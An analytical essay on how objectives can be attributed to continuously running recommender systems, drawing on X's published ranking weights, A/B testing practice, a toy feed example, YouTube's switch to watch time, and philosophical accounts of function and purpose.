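# Attributing Objectives to Optimisation Systems That Run Continuously

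## How a feed recommender runs

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or settings to raise or lower some measured quantity. Many optimisers stop once they have produced a result, such as a program that computes the shortest delivery route through forty addresses. A continuously running optimiser is a deployed system that keeps choosing actions to raise such a quantity, while its operators or their software keep updating it on the results. Social media feeds are the most familiar kind. Others include pricing algorithms that adjust to each day's sales and language models that companies retrain on their users' reactions.

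People often talk about continuously running optimisation systems as if they had goals. They say, for example, that a feed "wants" to keep its users scrolling, or that it has strayed from the goal its makers gave it. Judging such claims requires some knowledge of how the system works internally, and feeds are the best documented case.

A feed is the output of a recommender system, which selects items for a person from a stock too large to look through. The first recommenders appeared in the mid-1990s and asked people to rate what they read. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that users would not rate every post or film, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, and later to weighted mixtures of many kinds of behaviour. Recorded user behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time is usually called engagement. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender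 Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), platforms pick these behaviours because they are thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else.

### One request, step by step

When someone opens the "For You" tab on the social network X, the app requests posts from X's servers, which return a ranked list. X (2026) has published code for this feed and a description of each step.

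The server first fetches the user's recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts, a step called retrieval. One source supplies recent posts from followed accounts. A second searches the rest of the platform, which has too many posts to examine each one closely. It therefore uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to turn every post into a list of the same length, and the server takes the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes training such a pair of networks by adjusting both until closeness predicts engagement events such as likes. Engagement therefore shapes the list of candidates before any ranking takes place. Retrieval cuts millions of posts down to hundreds or thousands, according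 to *Phoenix*, the documentation of X's model.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words. Next, a larger neural network uses the user's history to predict the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Most of these actions are positive, such as liking, replying, sharing or lingering. The four negative ones are marking the post "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting.

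Scoring turns these probabilities into one number per post:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. The server lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list and finally checks it for spam and violent material. It also stores information about the request for future use.

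Instagram's feed works in much the same way. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early ranking stage and a late one, which scores a few hundred candidates per request using a weighted sum of predicted actions. Some platforms finally re-rank the remaining items by comparing them with one another, so that a single topic does not fill the screen.

Together, these steps implement a policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. For a feed, the situation is the user's record plus the posts available at that moment, and the action is the ordering the user sees. Two feeds with different code have the same policy if they would produce the same ordering in every situation.

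### Logging and retraining

The app records what users do as they scroll. Each record links a person and a post to an outcome, such as whether the person replied, and becomes a training example. Retraining adjusts the prediction model's numerical parameters so that its predictions come closer to what users did. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) divides this cycle into an allocation process and a learning process. The allocation process predicts the effects of showing each item, assigns values to those effects and selects what to show. The learning process collects data and updates the models that the allocation process uses.

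In 2021 and 2022, an update to one of Meta's recommendation models took roughly three to six hours to get from the machines that train the model to the machines that answer requests. By 2025 the delay was down to about a minute, according to Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025). Training does not pause. Engineers shortened the delay partly by sending out new values for some parameters while leaving others unchanged, so a server may spend half an hour answering requests with a mixture of old and new values. Some teams test each update for tens of minutes before release, while others release updates after only basic checks and rely on rolling back quickly if something breaks.

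### A/B tests

Retraining changes the numbers inside a model, but it does not add a new kind of prediction or alter the weights in the scoring formula. Staff have traditionally made those changes, using A/B tests to choose between versions. They randomly assign users to two groups, give one group the current version and the other the candidate, and compare what the groups do. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would plausibly produce is an effect of the change. The selection metric is the quantity staff use to decide which version to keep.

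Every new scoring term on Instagram's feed goes through a live randomised test. For most of the changes that Chen and colleagues studied, the main selection metric was sessions, or separate visits to the app, which they consider the hardest metric to inflate by reordering posts. The gains are tiny. One change went live after raising sessions by 0.066 per cent, which counts as a meaningful amount on an app of that size. When the team tested the same change again after eight weeks, the gain in sessions had disappeared, although the change still raised the time people spent on the feed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the retuning of the rest of the system. An A/B test measures a change's effect on the system as it was during the test, and that effect can differ once the system has been retuned.

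Staff sometimes approve a change for reasons other than sessions. They approved one because it raised users' interest in posts from accounts those users did not follow, even though it cut time spent by 0.118 per cent. Some companies set a written rule for these decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes candidate rules at Netflix. The simplest is to launch whichever version shows the largest statistically significant gain in a chosen metric. Netflix compared the rules using data from 123 past tests.

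Platforms run a great many such tests. Instagram ran more than 1,000 models in 2025 and launched more than ten a week, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), with experimental models serving small slices of traffic beside the main ones. At YouTube, language-model agents now propose changes to the ranking system, write the code, train the new version and put it into live tests, while people supply the initial idea and review the results. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at around a hundred experiments a week, compared with between one and ten by hand. The agents may even rewrite the reward on which the ranking model trains. In the system that *AutoLR* (2026) describes, agents also do the research, coding and training, but engineers decide which changes enter a live test and which go out to everyone.

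### Proxies and time horizons

The quantities above are all proxies, which are measures used in place of what people care about. Stray and colleagues say that most metrics in this field are proxies. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as the sign that an article was valuable to the reader, but clickbait attracts clicks even when the article has little value.

Platforms can use surveys to measure the gap between the interests they infer and those viewers report. On Facebook Reels, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers a single question about how well a video matches their interests. The company's earlier rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that viewers disagreed with more than half of the matches the rules identified. Engineers then trained a model to predict the survey answers and added its output to the ranking formula. Meta's *Adapting the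 Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that, in an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement also rose by 5.2 per cent, so a better proxy need not reduce engagement. A survey answer is still a proxy, because it records what a person says about one video just after watching it.

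Proxies also differ in time horizon. A system is myopic if it optimises only the immediate result of each action. X's scoring formula is myopic because it rates each post by the user's likely reaction to that post. The ranking model on YouTube's watch page instead estimates the longer-run value of an ordering, using a reward built from what users do over a session. The two approaches can recommend opposite things, as with fresh content on Pinterest, which a myopic system would have left out. In a long Pinterest experiment, one group of users got no fresh content and a comparison group lost the same amount of content picked at random. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that showing fresh items made results worse in the short term, but that the later gain in people coming back outweighed the loss.

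Even if the scoring formula is myopic, the system as a whole may not be. If staff keep whichever version brings people back more often over several weeks, they are selecting for delayed effects.

### What changes when the optimiser never stops

X's public release includes a downloadable model that no longer trains and describes the production model, which trains continuously on live data. The downloadable model is a frozen checkpoint, a copy of a small model's parameters at one moment, so it will return the same predictions next year if given the same history and posts. Nobody can say what the production model will predict from those inputs by then, because training keeps changing its parameters.

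New posts arrive in a feed and users' tastes shift, so the best ordering this morning is out of date by tonight. The recommender therefore never produces a final answer that can be checked against a request, as the delivery route could be checked against what the customer asked for. Anyone who wants to know what the system is optimising has to pick a period to observe, and the objective they infer may depend on which period they pick.

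A feed recommender also affects the data it learns from, whereas the forty addresses stay the same whichever routes the program considers. The feed learns from reactions to posts that it selected, and it has no record of how people would have reacted to the rest. Chen and colleagues note that a post's popularity rate, which they use as an input to ranking, is "partly a product of the ranker". Creators also make more of what the feed shows, and users' moods and habits may change with what they see.

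Staff keep changing the weights, the predicted actions and the models while the recommender runs. Any claim about the system's goal depends on whether "the system" means the prediction model, the model together with its retraining, or the whole operation, including the people and agents who run the tests.

### A toy feed

A very small example keeps these distinctions in view. Each day a feed shows one item to a user, and the item is either calm or provocative. On any given day the user is either settled or agitated, and the feed can tell which from recent behaviour. The only engagement it records is a click, with these probabilities:

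| User today | Clicks a calm item | Clicks a provocative item |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agitated | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A provocative item also leaves the user agitated the next day, while a calm item leaves the user settled. In surveys, users say that the calm items were worth their time and the provocative ones were not. The numbers are invented, but the pattern has a real counterpart. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study which found that X's feed treats outrage as a sign of interest.

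A myopic policy shows the item more likely to be clicked today. It shows calm items to a settled user (a 0.5 chance of a click versus 0.4) and provocative items to an agitated one (0.8 versus 0.3). Neither user's state then changes. But a single provocative item, shown by accident or as an experiment, is enough to make a settled user agitated, and from then on the policy shows provocative items every day until something interrupts it.

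Suppose staff run an A/B test on settled users. Version A is the myopic policy, and version B shows provocative items every day. After one day A is ahead, with 0.5 expected clicks per user against 0.4. B's expected clicks rise to 0.8 per day from the second day, so after two weeks B is ahead, with 0.4 + 13 × 0.8 = 10.8 clicks per user against 14 × 0.5 = 7. Staff who judge by clicks therefore keep A if the test lasts one day and B if it lasts two weeks, while staff who judge by the surveys keep A in either case.

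Versions A and B both show an agitated user one provocative item after another. Version A does this because its rule considers only today's click. Version B's rule doesn't use clicks at all, but staff adopted it because of the clicks they counted over two weeks. A third feed might have learned the same behaviour from a reward that added up clicks over many days. Nobody in any of these cases wrote down "make users agitated", and the users say they would rather have had something else. This leaves open what objective to attribute to a feed that shows provocative items.

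## The objective its designers write down

One simple answer is that a feed's objective is the quantity its designers wrote its code to maximise, such as X's weighted score. This quantity is the system's specified objective. Anyone with access to the code can check it, and it is close to what engineers mean by an "objective function".

Taking a system's objective to be the one its designers write down gives an odd result for the toy feed. Version A's code picks the item most likely to be clicked today, so its objective is today's clicks. Version B's code shows a provocative item every day and maximises nothing, so by this standard it has no objective, even though staff adopted it for the clicks it brought in. Real feeds have the opposite problem, because their code and the procedures around it contain several quantities to maximise.

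### Several quantities at once

Ovadya and Thorburn call this layered arrangement an "optimization stack". At the top, staff decide which effects to predict, how to weight them and what data to collect, often with the help of A/B tests. Below that, training makes the predictions more accurate, and the ranking step picks the items that score highest under the formula. At the bottom, users and creators adjust their behaviour to get what they want from the feed.

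Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. For yes-or-no outcomes, engineers commonly use log loss. If the model gave probability p to what then happened, the loss is −ln(p). A model that predicts a 0.8 chance of a click has a loss of 0.22 if the user clicks and 1.61 if the user doesn't. Over many cases, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. A correct forecast that somebody will report a post reduces the loss just as a correct forecast of a like does, and more clicks do not in themselves lower it.

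The weighted score assigns values to those same forecasts, so that a likely report counts against a post. The loss and the score can vary independently. Versions A and B of the toy feed could share one prediction model, and so have the same loss, while showing settled users opposite things. In X's code, the model predicts whether a user will visit the author's profile, but in August 2026 that prediction had a weight of zero. A better forecast of profile visits would have lowered the loss without adding anything to any post's score.

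The selection metric, such as the number of sessions on Instagram, belongs to the design level. It rates whole versions of the system by what users did, while the score rates single posts by what the model predicts users will do.

The firm's revenue or growth target sits above all of these, though it is not one of Ovadya and Thorburn's levels. Staff may choose a metric such as sessions as a proxy for this target because they expect it to lead to revenue. Revenue can also affect the feed more directly. On X, the software that places advertisements may reorder posts after ranking so that each advertisement appears beside suitable material, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through X's code. Advertising can therefore change what users see even though it is not part of the score.

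### X's published weights

X released its ranking code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to repeat the release every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X's documentation, updated on 15 May, gave the formula and the sign of each weight, but not its value. X added the values to its official repository on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026). X said its aim was to let people judge for themselves whether the platform limits their reach (quoted in Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026).

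The company, then called Twitter, had also published weights in 2023. Social Media Today listed the positive ones at the time, and *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the weight for reports. The marketing agency Foreground Digital copied the August 2026 figures in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
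| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights matter for the order of posts, because doubling every weight would double every score. The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like in 2023 to 10 times in 2026. The largest positive weight was for a conversation between the user and the author in 2023, and for passing the post on in 2026.

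Each weight multiplies the model's estimate of how likely one particular viewer is to take an action, not a count of likes or reports. The ratios between weights therefore don't show how many likes a report cancels, although Social Media Today described the August weights as points per action and a claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Suppose a viewer has a 0.1 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the score and the report takes away 234 × 0.0001 = 0.023, so the post still has a positive score.

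According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often users take it. If users like one post in twenty and copy the link of one in a thousand, a like contributes an average of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to a post's score, while a copied link contributes only 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 despite having forty times the weight. To tell how much of the weight of 20 reflects value and how much corrects for rarity, a reader would need the actual frequencies, which are not in the formula.

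### The same predictions in opposite orders

With the predictions held fixed, a change of weights can reverse a ranking. Take two posts, with these invented predictions for one user:

| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Provocative post | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

If likes and replies each have weight 1 and "not interested" has weight −2, the calm post scores 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.20 and the provocative one scores 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.10. Raising the reply weight to 5 changes the scores to 0.28 and 0.50, respectively. The provocative post ranks higher once the reply weight exceeds 2.25, even though the model's predictions about the user and its loss stay the same.

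Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to attract a response. Angry replies led the feed to show people more such posts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier describing the remedy as a "15x boost" to the reply prediction on friends' posts. The code adds 15 to the base weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large rather than 15 times. The change lifts friends' posts above strangers' angry posts, whose scores stay the same. Bier said that it cut ragebait by an order of magnitude but gave no measurements.

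The reason for a weight is harder to determine than its size. In July, Bier announced what appears to be the same change and explained that the ranking lacked data on mutual follows, so friends turned up less often in people's replies and the replies felt like a "battleground", according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026). An extra 15 on the reply weight is equally consistent with wanting to bring friends together and wanting to suppress ragebait.

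Several adjustments follow the weighted sum, so X's feed does not quite maximise it. The server multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75. An author's first post in a batch keeps its full score, but the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third 43.75 per cent. Suppose the provocative post above is a stranger's second post in the batch and the calm one is a friend's first. With the reply weight at 5, the provocative post drops from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.23, below the calm post's 0.28. Another rule lifts one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, even if its score would not have put it there. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes a step that trades some score for variety. A formula covering all of this would be much longer than the one in X's documentation.

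### A formula that keeps moving

The numbers have not stood still since August. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, follows the weight on "not interested" through successive releases:

| Release | Weight on "not interested" |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| Early December | −55.72 |

The first two steps are increases of exactly ten per cent, which looks like deliberate tuning. Although the penalty for "not interested" grew in the file, it fell from the equivalent of 86.4 likes to 78.7, because the weight on a like rose faster over the same months, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty did grow relative to the weight on a report, which stayed at −234.

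Staff make some changes in response to what people do with the feed. Two days after the August release, Foreground Digital advised its readers to write posts that people would forward, because copying a link had the highest weight. By December the code referred to a check for "copy link bait", along with labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. In the code, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm that X had turned on the last switch needed for this rule. Creators at the bottom level of the stack had been optimising against the formula, and staff at the top had changed it in response. Nobody has shown that publishing the weights made such posts more common.

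The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that Twitter had already updated its file of weights once since releasing it, and that platforms adjust such weights often. If a feed's goal is its current formula, X's feed has had at least five goals since August. This usage is consistent, but it makes it almost impossible to say that the feed has departed from its goal, because each edit would give the feed a new goal to match.

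### The length of a test

The selection metric also depends on how long staff run the test, a choice that appears in neither the loss nor the score. In the toy feed's A/B test, the always-calm feed won over one day and the always-provocative feed won over two weeks. After n days, the calm feed has 0.5n expected clicks per user and the provocative feed has 0.8n − 0.4, so the provocative feed leads from the second day on.

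Suppose now that the provocative feed also drives people away, and that one in twenty of its remaining users gives up the app each night. Nobody leaves the calm feed. The last column gives clicks per user who started the test:

| Length of test | Always calm | Always provocative | Always provocative, with users leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 days | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 days | 5.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
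| 30 days | 15.0 | 23.6 | 12.2 |

If no users leave, the same feed wins a two-day test and a thirty-day test. If users leave, the calm feed wins a one-day test, the provocative feed wins tests of two to nineteen days, and the calm feed wins tests of twenty days or more. The items, users, code of both versions and metric (total clicks) are the same in every case.

Staff who run ten-day tests are therefore selecting for total clicks over ten days, including clicks that come from having made users agitated, and ignoring everything that happens from day eleven. No code in either version mentions a ten-day total. The staff may not have thought of it as a goal either, since the length of a test often depends on practical matters, such as how soon a team needs an answer and how many users it takes to detect a small difference. A longer test is not necessarily a better guide to what users want. In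 the version where nobody leaves, a longer test only makes the provocative feed look better, while users keep saying in surveys that its items were not worth their time.

### YouTube rewrites its objective

YouTube is the best-known case of designers replacing one specified objective with another. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at the company, described this in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The recommender at first relied on clicks, which the site counted as views. Many viewers clicked on a video and soon left, so in 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendations. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but the company kept the change.

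Watch time also became a company-wide growth target, so for a while the ranking system and the company's target used the same unit. YouTube's managers set out in 2012 to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, as the investor John Doerr recounts in *Measure What Matters* (2018).

But people don't always value what they watch for a long time. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer these surveys, so engineers trained a model to predict what they would have answered.

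Three invented videos show how much depends on the choice between these measures:

| | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Share of viewing rated four or five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with a misleading title | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bicycle repair lesson | 0.10 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Long compilation of clips | 0.08 | 12 | 0.3 |

A recommender that ranks by clicks puts the misleading video first. If it ranks by expected watch time, the compilation comes first, with 0.08 × 12 = 0.96 minutes each time YouTube offers it, against 0.60 for the lesson and 0.15 for the misleading video. If it counts only highly rated minutes, the lesson comes first with 0.48, ahead of the compilation's 0.29 and the misleading video's 0.03.

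The early recommender did what it was built to do, which was to find videos that people would click on. The staff who replaced clicks with watch time in 2012 thought that clicks were the wrong target. They were judging the specified objective against a further aim, which Goodrow describes as giving viewers more value. If the recommender's goal were by definition whatever its code maximised, the change could only have replaced one goal with another, and could not have corrected a mistake.

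Viewers' interests may not have been the real aim, since longer viewing also leaves more room for advertisements. The fall in views shows that YouTube would give up one kind of engagement, but it wanted more watch time, which is also engagement. The surveys are somewhat better evidence of concern for viewers, because they allow a video to lose credit for time people spent on it. They aren't conclusive, since satisfied viewers may also come back more often. Either way, the aim that guided the revision was not part of the formula.

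YouTube's AI agents can now rewrite the ranking model's reward, so a person no longer has to write every revision. If an agent proposes a new reward and it does better in a live test, people may have written down only the metric they used to judge the test.

### What the code settles

Reading X's code settles some disputes. On 13 August 2026, the scoring formula lowered a post's score for a predicted report, added nothing for a predicted profile visit, and reduced the score of a stranger's post by a quarter. Foreground Digital lists no weight for anger or political leaning, so if the feed favours either, it does so through predictions of actions such as replies and shares, or through a part of the system outside the formula. People can also use the published code to correct mistakes about the formula, such as the belief that one report cancels out 468 likes.

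The code does not show which posts a given person will see, because that depends on predicted probabilities and X has not released the parameters of its production model. *What's missing* (2026) lists other gaps in the August release, including the advertising auction, the live retrieval server and the way X assembles a user's history. Researchers had already complained about the January code in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). One reason, according to experts cited in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, is that AI largely fills the feed and the data behind that AI is unclear. The weights X has since released address only part of this complaint. They set how much a predicted reply counts, but the unpublished parameters determine what leads the model to predict one.

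Full access to the parameters would not reveal the history of selection. X's repository contains the version that staff kept. To learn why they kept it, an outsider would need the rejected versions, the metric used to compare them and the number of days each test ran. The toy feed's version B is the extreme case, since its code contains no reference to the clicks that led to its adoption.

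## Purpose read from what a system does

If a feed's code leaves out the reason staff adopted it, an observer can look at the feed's results instead. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, recommended this approach in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise*. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves, and he summed up his advice as "the purpose of a system is what it does". According to Quality Digest, Beer held that a good observer attributes a purpose to a system based on its actions. He saw no point in claiming that a system is for something it constantly fails to do.

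In a 2001 speech, Beer said that the dictum stands for "bald fact", which he thought a better starting point for an inquiry than good intentions, expectations, moral judgements or ignorance of the circumstances. He also accepted that the purpose people see in a system depends on their point of view. When his car needed spare parts, the manufacturer moved them slowly between repair shops. Beer guessed that the company saw this as a way to keep less money tied up in stock, but to him as a customer it was a system for not supplying spare parts. Similarly, an advertiser might describe a feed as a way to reach customers, while a user might describe it as a way to waste their time.

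### The dispute of 2025

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised Stafford Beer's dictum that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). He gave the example of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients, though curing only two-thirds is not its purpose. Similarly, New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but they exist to carry people. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander argues that people need to be able to call the emissions a side effect, and that the dictum removes the distinction between a system's purpose and its side effects.

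Alexander's argument about the hospital rests on prediction. Suppose its cure rate is about to rise from 66 to 70 per cent. Administrators who wanted exactly 66 per cent would welcome a plan to bring the rate back down, but real administrators would sack whoever proposed it. "Cure as many patients as possible" predicts what they do, so Alexander considers it the better description of the hospital's purpose. Knowing a system's purpose can help predict its behaviour even when the system usually fails. For example, an intelligence agency that rarely keeps foreign spies out will still try to catch them by interviewing its staff and intercepting messages.

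Many readers replied that the dictum covers only results that persist and that people tolerate. On this reading, if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, an observer should consider whether it is succeeding at a different one. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering, but persistence can have other causes. The problem may be hard, or groups with opposed aims may cancel each other out. In San Francisco, some groups build shelters for homeless people and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Homelessness continues even though each group does what it claims to do.

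Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander* (2025), suggests telling these cases apart by asking whether a bad result comes from the difficulty of the task or from what the system rewards and penalises. Few changes the Ukrainian army could make to itself would end the stalemate with Russia, so the stalemate is poor evidence of the army's purpose. A civil service that rewards caution could reward speed instead, so its slowness is better evidence. Reddy also thinks that goals belong to individuals, because they are mental states, while purposes belong to systems. An institution's founders, leaders and staff may all have different goals, and it isn't clear whose should count as the institution's purpose.

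If Bier was right that changing one weight cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, then by Reddy's standard outrage on X looks like a product of the feed's structure rather than a hard fact about people. But Bier also said that staff made the change because they objected to ragebait. Under the reading that requires tolerance, outrage might have counted as a purpose of X's feed only until staff acted against it.

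Leah Libresco Sargeant, one of Alexander's commenters, proposed asking whether the system would happily switch to producing the good result without the bad one. A cancer hospital, for example, would. Alexander found the test interesting but wondered who would do the switching. A charity's board, junior staff and donors might all support giving the poor the same help without paying the chief executive, but the chief executive would presumably object.

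Only some changes to a feed's ranking would help reveal its purpose. When Meta added predicted survey answers to its Reels ranking, satisfaction and engagement both rose, so a company that cared only about engagement would have made the same change. A change that reduced outrage but also lowered engagement would reveal more about the company's priorities.

People disagree partly about what the sentence means. Nelson Elhage, on the blog Nelhage, points out that people use it both as advice to study a system's actual behaviour and as grounds for suspecting that its operators secretly intend a persistent harm. Elhage considers the advice close to a truism. The suspicion is only a rule of thumb and needs other evidence to support it.

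The same ambiguity affects claims about outrage. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that engagement-driven ranking disproportionately amplifies posts that provoke anger and outrage, because such posts reliably produce quick, predictable reactions. This is a claim about the results of ranking, and feeds also spread news, sell advertisements and drain phone batteries, so calling outrage the purpose requires a rule for choosing among these results. Philosophers of biology and AI researchers have developed more precise rules than Beer's.

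### The effect that explains why a thing exists

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed an analysis of functions that Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with reorienting the whole debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), revised in 2026, gives Wright's two conditions. The function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
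- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps to explain why animals have hearts. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't a function because it doesn't explain why people have noses. Ruth Millikan and others tied this idea to natural selection in the selected-effect account, which says that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past.

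A device can have a function in this sense without being able to perform it, as Millikan points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, the hospital can have the function of curing patients even though it fails to cure a third of them. That failure is not its function, since nobody built the hospital or keeps it open because of it.

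Feed rankers do not reproduce, so the biological version does not apply to them directly. The philosopher Justin Garson has broadened it to cover things that an organism retains, rather than reproduces, because of what they do. A/B testing is similar because staff keep some versions of a ranker and discard others, but applying the idea to software extends it further.

Wright's original conditions cover artefacts, but they count too many effects as functions. Suppose a fault in a feed hides complaints about that fault from the engineers who would fix it. The fault persists because it hides complaints, so under Wright's conditions, hiding complaints is its function. The fault is excluded if we also require that somebody compared versions and kept one for its effects. Christopher Boorse and other critics also attacked Wright's analysis with counterexamples.

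Under this test, producing outrage is a function of the ranker if staff kept the ranker, instead of an alternative, because of the outrage it produces. In the toy feed, the always-provocative version B won the two-week test, by 10.8 clicks per user to 7, only because provocative items leave users agitated and agitated users click more. If the items had left users settled, B would have collected 14 × 0.4 = 5.6 clicks per user and lost. Agitating users therefore helps explain why staff kept B, so it counts as one of B's functions even if they looked only at clicks and did not know that anyone was agitated.

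Staff kept version A after a one-day test on settled users because such users click calm items more often. The test included no agitated users, so A's tendency to show them provocative items played no role in the decision. Keeping those users agitated is therefore a side effect of A, though it is a function of B, which treats them the same way.

Retraining complicates the attribution of a function because it selects for accurate forecasts. A model that has learned to predict a user's replies to infuriating posts will keep that ability through retraining, even if the scoring formula uses the predictions to hide those posts. Evidence that provoking outrage is a function of the system therefore has to come from the choice of weights and versions. An outsider would need the test records, which are missing from X's published code, and some sign that the winner's lead in those tests came from provocative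 posts.

Functions can also change over time. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in courtship, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped in flight. Some philosophers therefore define a trait's function by recent selection only. The Instagram change whose gain in sessions had vanished after eight weeks is a similar case. If staff now keep it because people spend more time on the feed, its function has changed from increasing sessions to increasing time spent.

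Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that a single past effect often explains little about why a trait is there (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A trait may help or harm depending on how common it is, and traits evolve together with the environment that selects them. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is less severe if evolution usually settles into a stable equilibrium. His reply applies less well to a feed like X's, where staff change the weights every few weeks and creators adapt to them.

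### A contribution to a larger system

In *Functional analysis* (1975), the philosopher Cummins argued that functions explain how a larger system does what it does. He complained that earlier writers had relied on undefended assumptions, including that a function should explain why a thing is present. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, and a piston's function is its contribution to a car's capacity to carry people. On this causal-role account, history is irrelevant, so a part that arrived by accident yesterday has a function today if it contributes today.

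The test has a blank to fill in. An observer must name a containing system and one of its capacities, and then work out whether outrage contributes to it. Take the company as the system and earning revenue as the capacity, and suppose that every click in the toy feed brings in one cent of advertising. For each thousand people who start on a feed, the revenue is:

| Period | Always calm | Always provocative, with users leaving |
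|---|---|---|
| First 10 days | $50 | $60 |
| First 30 days | $150 | $122 |

Provocative items contribute to the company's capacity to earn money over ten days but reduce its capacity to do so over thirty. Nothing in Cummins's account makes either capacity the right one.

On a real feed, clicks are not a reliable measure of revenue either, so high engagement with angry posts would not show that they make the platform money. Advertisers may not want to appear next to furious arguments, and X's software already rearranges posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones. A platform could measure how much provocative posts contribute to its revenue by showing fewer of them to a random group of users and comparing the advertising income from that group with the income from everyone else.

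The observer could also choose a system other than the company. Outrage may contribute to a political campaign's capacity to raise money, or to a household's capacity to quarrel. In biology, the same method can show how a part contributes to disease or death, which some philosophers see as a virtue and others as a sign that the method is too permissive. The causal-role account also doesn't allow for malfunction, and Cummins rejected the demand that it should. On this account, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood lacks that function. Somebody who wants to say that a feed has gone wrong therefore needs a standard from outside the account, such as the feed's history of selection or its designers' intentions.

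Several philosophers, including Millikan, think biology needs both notions of function, because one explains why a part exists and the other describes what it contributes now. The distinction also applies well to rankers. Staff may have kept a ranker because it increased sessions, but that gain has since vanished, and the ranker now brings in money through outrage that nobody selected it to produce.

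### Coming back after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The definition does not refer to designers, past selection or revenue. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess halfway through, the later steps still bring it to the right answer.

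Billiard balls in motion do not behave like this, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap does not either, because it keeps water inside the bottle, but water that has got outside does not tend to return.

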